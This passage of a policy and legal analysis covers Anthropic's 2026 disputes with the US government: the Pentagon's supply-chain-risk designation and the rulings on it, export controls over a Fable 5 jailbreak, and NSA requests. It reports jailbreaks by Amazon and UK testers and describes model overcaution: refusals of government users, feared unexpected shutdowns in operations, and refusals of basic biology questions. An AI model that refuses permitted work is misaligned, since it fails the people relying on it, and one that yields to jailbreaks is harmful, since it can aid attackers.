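| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect? | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use |
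| Does the supplier get a hearing first? | The statute doesn't require one, but Congress must receive an explanation | Yes, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Which court reviews it? | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

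### The California case

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 against all three actions before her. Such an injunction suspends a measure while a case continues. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, she called the government's theory "Orwellian" and thought Anthropic would probably win on free speech, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other vendors. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

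On August 27 Lin ruled on the claims themselves, mostly in Anthropic's favor. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that the case involved a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin answered that people can speak on matters of public concern while they bargain. She found the motive in the officials' own words, especially Hegseth's post and Michael's memo.

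Lin also used one of the government's filings against it. The department wrote that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If that was the real fear, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing, so its refusal to sign does not explain the designation. The argument is clever, but it relies on a later legal brief as evidence of Hegseth's thinking in February, when he made the penalty depend on whether Amodei accepted the terms.

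Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin declined to apply that looser test because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, though she thought Anthropic would win under it too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

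Lin concluded that when Congress passed Section 3252, it was worried about covert attacks, not about a supplier that openly argues over terms. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

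The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none of the letters discussed less intrusive measures. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company.

Anthropic did not see the reasons for the designation until it had sued, so it had no earlier chance to correct the mistaken belief that it could shut Claude off remotely. Michael repeated that claim in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one a week later. Lin also doubted that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur, since they were discussing its newer model, Mythos, with the company.

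Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, the most dangerous measure for the company. Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week.

### The Washington case

Anthropic asked a court in Washington to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. On April 8 three judges refused, without ruling on whether the designation was lawful, so it stayed in force throughout the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States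 Department of War*.

At the May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The government conceded that this is equally true of other companies' models. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

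On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

#### Whether motive matters

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that FASCSA was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, since the acts it lists include sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions. Katsas gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". He also read "deny" neutrally, as declining to allow something.

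Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. Katsas called this a "certainty" in Anthropic's case, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

#### Whether the fear was reasonable

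Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, on occasions when Claude had refused government users, and on a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put into the record identify that operation as the capture of Maduro. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas, who found it "deeply sobering" that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" might make a military operation fail.

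Some of this evidence is weak. The two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model.

Accounts of the overseas operation also differ. Katsas wrote that a dispute arose over what the contract allowed. According to Steptoe's summary, Anthropic asserted that the operation would break its terms. Lin found only that an executive had "questioned" the use.

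Katsas's better argument is that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design future versions of Claude to block work that the department considered authorized (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This fear is more plausible than the abandoned claim about a remote shutdown, but the department's tests could miss a rare refusal in any vendor's model.

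#### Speech and due process

The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but found no link between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

On due process, the majority held that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond. FASCSA allows a delay in urgent cases, and Hegseth had found this case urgent. Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government could answer that reducing a risk may be urgent even if removing it takes months.

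The two courts also disagreed about whether an earlier hearing could have changed Hegseth's mind, given his determination to go ahead. The D.C. Circuit excused procedural shortcomings because a hearing "would not have affected" his decision, a phrase that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes from Anthropic's petition. Lin thought he might have changed his mind if he had known more. Her approach seems better, because otherwise an official could avoid the duty to listen by making it clear in advance that he wouldn't listen.

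### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and concluded that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her dissent, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes, draws on the surrounding words and the law's legislative history. The list runs from sabotage to malicious functions, so "otherwise manipulate" most naturally means something similar. Anthropic had not deceived anyone, because it had stated its restrictions in the contract and explained them to the department.

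She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor would count as a certain manipulator if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department found unreasonable. The definition may be even broader, because every software company arranges and controls how its product works.

The majority's reading has some merit. Congress wrote "adversary" in Section 3252 but "any person" in FASCSA, and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. The law's other conditions could also limit the effect of the broad definition, since an official must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the court deferred to Hegseth on those conditions too, so they may not restrain officials much in practice.

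In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) agrees with Henderson on method. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

### How both courts could be right, and where they conflict

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her ruling but held that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive. FASCSA can therefore cover an honest supplier that section 3252 does not.

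The rulings on speech are much harder to reconcile, because both courts applied the First Amendment to mostly the same events. Some of the difference arises because Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including two angry social media posts and a ban that reached companies with no part in the dispute, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion that looks more like a customer's decision. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and Lin found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation as well as in the posts, so it is difficult to see how one designation could be punishment for speech and the other have nothing to do with it.

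### Which restrictions are still in force

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's products off its own systems and bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude, and a company that builds software for the Pentagon may use it in the rest of its business.

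The scope of the exclusion remained unclear. By October 19 the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which Steptoe says it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that Anthropic's products could not run on certain systems even outside contract work, which Steptoe thinks may go beyond what FASCSA allows.

### The request for a rehearing

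On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which lawyers call rehearing en banc. In its petition it made four arguments, which The Vanguard USA summarizes:

- The panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".
- Hegseth had bypassed the law's rules on notice and response.
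- The ruling conflicted with the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions on due process.
- The panel had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation.

The third argument may be the easiest for the full court to accept. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, who relied on that case, the court held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and hear a reply before it applies such a label. The September panel gave an American company less protection, although FASCSA's exception for urgent cases may explain why.

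Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

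Anthropic also had far more outside support than the department before the September ruling. The opinion lists fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from Alan Rozenshtein, who had analyzed the Defense Production Act threat, and another from OpenAI and Google employees. The department had one, from Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs for Anthropic shows how worried other companies and former officials were, but it evidently did not sway the majority.

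In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Foretek also reports that on November 18 the government argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the court to settle. The government had good reason to argue this, since courts reserve en banc hearings for important questions or conflicts between their own decisions. But the claim is hard to believe about a ruling that may let an agency exclude any supplier whose software restrictions it dislikes.

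Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are a short record, and the court seems not to have announced a decision by early December.

### Does the ruling discourage safeguards?

CCIA, a technology trade group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the ruling turned a safeguard against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism". If so, a vendor that wants to avoid the same treatment could drop its restrictions, hide them or stay out of defense work.

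A company can easily drop its contract limits by accepting "all lawful uses", which leaves the department no term to object to, but its model may still be trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological weapons, for example, and that also counts as manipulation under Katsas's definition. A vendor that signs everything the Pentagon wants could therefore still meet the definition, and would depend on officials finding its model's refusals acceptable. This would give it a reason to leave out any safeguard that officials might dislike.

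Hiding a restriction would be reckless, because if the department found it, the vendor would look like the deceptive supplier that Henderson and Lin thought these laws were meant to catch. Vendors are more likely to publish less. Katsas used Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude and introduced part of it with "As Anthropic admits". A lawyer at another lab might reasonably advise saying less about what its models refuse and why, and the military would then know less about the models it buys.

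Some companies could do without the Pentagon's business. But a lab whose model reaches the Pentagon through contractors would have to restrict those contractors too. The companies that signed classified agreements in May did so after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

No vendor is publicly known to have taken any of these steps because of the September ruling. The labs that accepted "any lawful use" did so months earlier, so the ruling could not have influenced them, though the designation may have influenced some.

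The main reply is that a buyer may decline a product it cannot rely on. If software stops working during an operation, its developer's good intentions do not make the soldiers using it any safer. Motive is a poor test of reliability, and Katsas was right to separate the two. Even Thayer, who thinks Lin gave this problem too little weight, agrees with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

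The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic without a designation. A designation mainly adds control over other companies' products. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. She pointed to an existing rule against subcontracts of more than $45,000 with companies the government has barred or suspended. But the government's argument had some merit, because that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include ordinary versions of Claude.

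The government could have met that need without the label by making a rule on which models contractors may use in military systems. Vendors would still have some reason to drop limits that cost them sales, but every supplier faces that kind of pressure from a large customer.

### Does going to court settle the dispute?

The lawsuits have narrowed the dispute. The government dropped its claim about a remote shutdown and stopped defending the ban on all commercial dealings. After the two rulings, the remaining penalty is fairly close to an ordinary customer's refusal to buy, apart from the label and the effect on contractors. The cases also made Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei public, so outsiders no longer have to rely on what each side told the press.

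The lawsuits may also have made a deal harder to reach. On March 4, Michael thought one was "very close", and Anthropic sued five days later. From then on, the government had to argue in court that the company was dangerous, and a new contract would have undercut that argument. The timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits ended the talks, because the designation and Amodei's leaked message came in the same week, and the department already had OpenAI as a replacement.

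Without Lin's injunction, though, Anthropic would have faced the full set of penalties for months and might have had to accept the department's terms to survive. The lawsuit prolonged the dispute partly by making it affordable for the company to hold out.

The cases could easily continue into 2027. The losing side in Washington can ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and the Ninth Circuit appeal was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the September ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

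Neither court can settle the original disagreement over terms. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still insist on "all lawful uses" and buy from someone else.

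## Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the US government

On April 7, 2026, five weeks after Anthropic received its designation letter from the Pentagon, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that much of the rest of the government wanted. It was a general-purpose model but was unusually good at hacking. In tests it found thousands of zero-days, or previously unknown software flaws, in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. When testers asked it to write code that exploited a flaw, it succeeded on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

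Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 40 vetted organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, rather than releasing it to the public. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was again deciding who could use its technology and for what, but this time most officials wanted access.

### The agencies that wanted Mythos

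The Treasury Department wanted to use Mythos to search the department's own systems for flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, was already testing the model, as were parts of the intelligence community. By the end of April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it too, Axios reported. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects government ones, belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the department that had designated Anthropic a security risk was using the company's most powerful model.

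On April 17 Amodei went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Axios reported that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. A Trump adviser said the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining". The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", though Trump told reporters he had "no idea" it had happened.

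One government official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and conceded that it was working. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Opinions varied even at the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reported that on May 14 Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" and wanted the government to work with industry.

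Mythos was probably the main reason for the April meeting, but there were others. On March 26, Judge Lin had suspended Trump's order to civilian agencies, so they could legally use Claude. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington had left the other designation in force, which gave Anthropic a new reason to negotiate. After that ruling, Anthropic hired consultants with connections to Trump's circle.

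### What came of the plan to bring Anthropic back

At the end of April, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models. The guidance might have reversed an instruction from the White House budget office not to use Anthropic. One source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House called talk of any policy the president had not announced "pure speculation".

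No such guidance seems to have been published. In May, Trump dropped a draft executive order that asked AI companies for 90 days' early access to their most capable models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It is unclear whether this order developed from the draft Axios had described. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get AI tools for cybersecurity. It does not mention Anthropic, the designation or the budget office's instruction.

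Agencies resumed using Anthropic's models without a general policy. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, CISA got full access to the model around June 10, though it still had no clear guidance from the White House. In July, Amazon began offering agencies another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, through GovCloud, its isolated cloud region for government work (AWSInsider, 2026). Lin's rulings had removed the legal barrier for civilian agencies, and the White House never had to admit that it had changed its mind.

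The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic. Axios had warned in April that lifting it would resolve little, since the two sides would still disagree about "all lawful purposes" and might repeat the same dispute.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying abilities as a new restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

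Amazon's researchers appear to have prompted this. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), reported that the researchers had used Fable to get information that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Bessent and other officials. His call was surprising because Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes analysts who suspected a commercial motive, since Amazon also sells rival models. But Amazon's researchers may simply have been alarmed.

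The alleged flaw was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. More than 40 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, agreed in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

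However, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way around Fable's safeguards within a few hours, a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, its testers could sometimes get Fable to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. They described this as substantial progress toward a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic replied that no tester had yet achieved a universal jailbreak and that no developer could prevent every narrow one. It is not known whether the British findings influenced the order.

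#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order, though a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for the order. The act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such "is-informed" letters to control chip sales to China, but had never used one this broadly.

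An export control was poorly suited to the problem because it is aimed only at foreigners, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order therefore affected many people who posed no particular danger. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight. French politicians called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. The Commerce Department probably chose an export control because it could impose one quickly and had no ordinary procedure for recalling an unsafe model.

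#### How the controls were lifted

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

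Anthropic made several concessions. It added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It promised to let the government test frontier models before release, to assign research teams to that work, and to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

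*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found Fable refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks under the new safeguards. Anthropic made concessions on how it releases models, but none of the reported terms changed the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that had caused its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Did the February refusal contribute?

The government had a security concern that did not depend on the Pentagon dispute. One of Anthropic's investors had raised the concern, and the order came from the Commerce Department, not from Hegseth. The administration also asked OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to restrict its next model to approved customers, and OpenAI did so (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*). Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason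 to slow a company that had cooperated. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, whereas the Pentagon's designation has lasted for months.

Other evidence suggests hostility. Two days after the order, Hegseth posted that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have dropped Anthropic. Anthropic had brought in a security researcher to assess Amazon's findings. The researcher had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, but the administration cast this person as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The June 12 order also covered only Anthropic's models, although Stamos and others said rival models had the same weakness. Just Security noted that this had led some people to suspect that the order was connected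 to the designation.

None of this shows that the February refusal caused the order. Hegseth's post shows that he was glad about the order, but not that he had any part in it. The attack on the researcher is stronger evidence of a link, because officials who saw Anthropic as a political opponent may have been slower to believe its technical explanations. Even then, the earlier dispute would be at most a background cause.

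A later refusal probably mattered more. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, wrote that in the days before the order, the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable, and he had declined. Bove cites a Politico report that also describes requests to pull the model voluntarily. If these accounts are right, officials ordered Anthropic to do what it had declined to do voluntarily.

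OpenAI's experience is a useful but imperfect comparison, because it agreed to hold back a model it had not yet released widely, which is much easier than withdrawing one that customers already use. Anthropic may also have had good technical reasons to refuse. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied as a general standard.

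### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the export controls, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make such emergencies less likely. It required the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

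The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but lawyers noticed that it created much of what a licensing system would need. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework "voluntary in form" and described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. CIO Dive attributed the change to Mythos, whose debut had forced the White House to consider a larger role in judging AI's risks. Democrats pointed out that Trump had previously rejected some of the same ideas.

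After June 12, labs had reason to doubt that they could safely decline a government review, because they knew the Commerce Department could send a private letter on a Friday afternoon and take their product off the market. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them, so it is hard to tell how often developers had a choice. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the testing as voluntary.

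In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Secret reviews without published standards meet few of those conditions, even if the NSA's technical judgments are good. A company that thinks the NSA is wrong has no obvious place to appeal.

### Mythos on a government cloud

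Anthropic's relationship with the rest of the government kept growing in the meantime. By December 1 the company had made a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available through GovCloud to cybersecurity teams in the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers can also use the model on GovCloud for work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control military technology. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak in June, runs GovCloud.

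Some participants in Anthropic's earlier pilot program reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, but Anthropic did not publish how many were serious or how many had been repaired. The contractor Booz Allen said one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months.

Public-sector teams have to pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet other requirements before they can use Mythos 5.2. A private company is therefore vetting government customers and restricting a powerful tool, without a public dispute. The conditions fit the teams' aims, since the teams want to find and fix flaws and Anthropic wants to limit the model to people who will do that. Hegseth, by contrast, objected to a limit that he thought might someday stop the military from doing something it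 wanted to do.

### The request to pause cryptography research

By late 2026, models like Mythos had become good enough at mathematics to threaten encryption, the coding that keeps data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published that July, described two early findings. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use.

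Later discoveries, which were unpublished, worried the government more. VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted the labs to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the labs' results.

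On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers are not affected. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were adding safeguards so that their models could not help develop new attacks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that they also planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

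The companies did not announce a pause, writing that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), said this appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. The companies may therefore have declined the central request while doing much of what the NSA wanted on secrecy.

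Both sides had a reasonable argument. The labs pointed out, in a text translated in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, that people trust encryption because experts keep trying to break it and fail. If experts find a weakness early, defenders have time to replace the system. But replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a thief would need only one copy of the right result. The labs' restrictions on access reduce the risk of theft, although each new discovery adds something worth stealing. The NSA may also have wanted to protect its own code-breaking, which depends partly on weaknesses others have not found.

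The administration did not visibly punish anyone for the answer. The White House shared OpenAI and Anthropic's statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". The companies had answered together, consulted officials about what to disclose, and avoided a public quarrel, each of which may have helped. It is too early to say that the matter is closed.

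### Why declining a request differs from refusing a sale

In February Anthropic refused to supply something on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei's reported refusal to withdraw Fable was different, because the company was refusing to stop something it was already doing. The same is true of its cryptography research, if Anthropic declined to pause it.

A government that cannot buy one company's model can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did, but going to a competitor does not make a dangerous model or discovery safer. If one lab stops its research and another continues, most of the risk remains. Officials therefore need every capable lab to agree, and they have a stronger reason to compel any that refuses.

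Hegseth complained that unelected executives were limiting the military, but Anthropic was only declining to take part. The democratic objection to unelected executives is stronger when a company releases a model despite a warning from officials, because the release exposes the public to a risk it did not choose. The objection would be stronger still if Congress had given an agency the power to decide, since an informal request has no legal force and may be mistaken.

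Anthropic and the government also swapped positions on caution. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that frontier models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, while officials were willing to accept more risk. In June, officials thought Fable was too dangerous to leave on the market, while Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough. A lab that asks the government to trust its caution will find it harder to dismiss the government's caution in another dispute, though it can be right both times.

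### Does a scarce capability bring the government back?

Anthropic's Mythos model is good evidence that agencies will deal with a company they have been told to avoid if it has something they badly need. The White House invited Amodei to visit ten days after Anthropic announced the model. The NSA used Mythos while its parent department was in court against Anthropic. Agencies wanted the model so much that officials considered reversing a policy they had announced two months earlier.

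In February, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, but that did not protect Anthropic. The Pentagon expected replacements and objected to Anthropic's terms. In April, civilian agencies had no comparable replacement for Mythos, and they wanted it for work that Anthropic was happy to support. Officials seem to return to a company with a scarce model when its limits do not interfere with what they want. Hegseth still did not lift the designation or accept the two exclusions.

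The evidence is at least as strong for the rival claim that a powerful model invites more state control. Within three months of announcing Mythos, Anthropic was dealing with a new testing framework, and the government had forced two of its models offline. By December the NSA was trying to influence which research Anthropic did. These controls also affected OpenAI, so they were probably a response more to the models' capabilities than to anyone's earlier refusal. They would likely have come eventually even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's contract.

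The two claims are compatible because officials wanted Mythos to find flaws for the Treasury but feared that it could also find them for thieves. Bessent met Amodei in April to discuss access to Mythos, and in June he took Jassy's call about the danger of Fable. The company's defense of Fable also weakened the idea that Anthropic's product was unique. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the order was unfair, but the government also had less reason to depend on Anthropic. This applies only to the simple flaws in dispute, since Mythos could do much more.

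The government therefore returned partly as a customer and partly as a supervisor, and its offices did not all take the same approach. The table lists the main acts that affected Anthropic in 2026. Some of the restrictive acts, such as the NSA's request, were not hostile to Anthropic in particular.

| Government body | Cooperative acts | Hostile or restrictive acts |
|---|---|---|
| White House | April 17: Wiles meets Amodei. Late April: staff reportedly draft guidance to bring Anthropic back. December 5: shares the labs' joint statement. | February 27: Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic. June, before the export order: reportedly asks Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5. |
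| Treasury | April: seeks access to Mythos. April 17: Bessent joins the White House meeting. | None reported. |
| Commerce | June 26: allows Mythos 5 for selected organizations. June 30: lifts the remaining controls. September: Lutnick says "We trust Anthropic". | June 12: bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| CISA | April: tests Mythos. June: gets full access to Mythos Preview. | None reported. |
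| NSA (part of the Defense Department) | By late April: uses Mythos. From June: tests models under Executive Order 14409, which also gives it influence over releases. | Weeks before December 3: reportedly asks Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research. |
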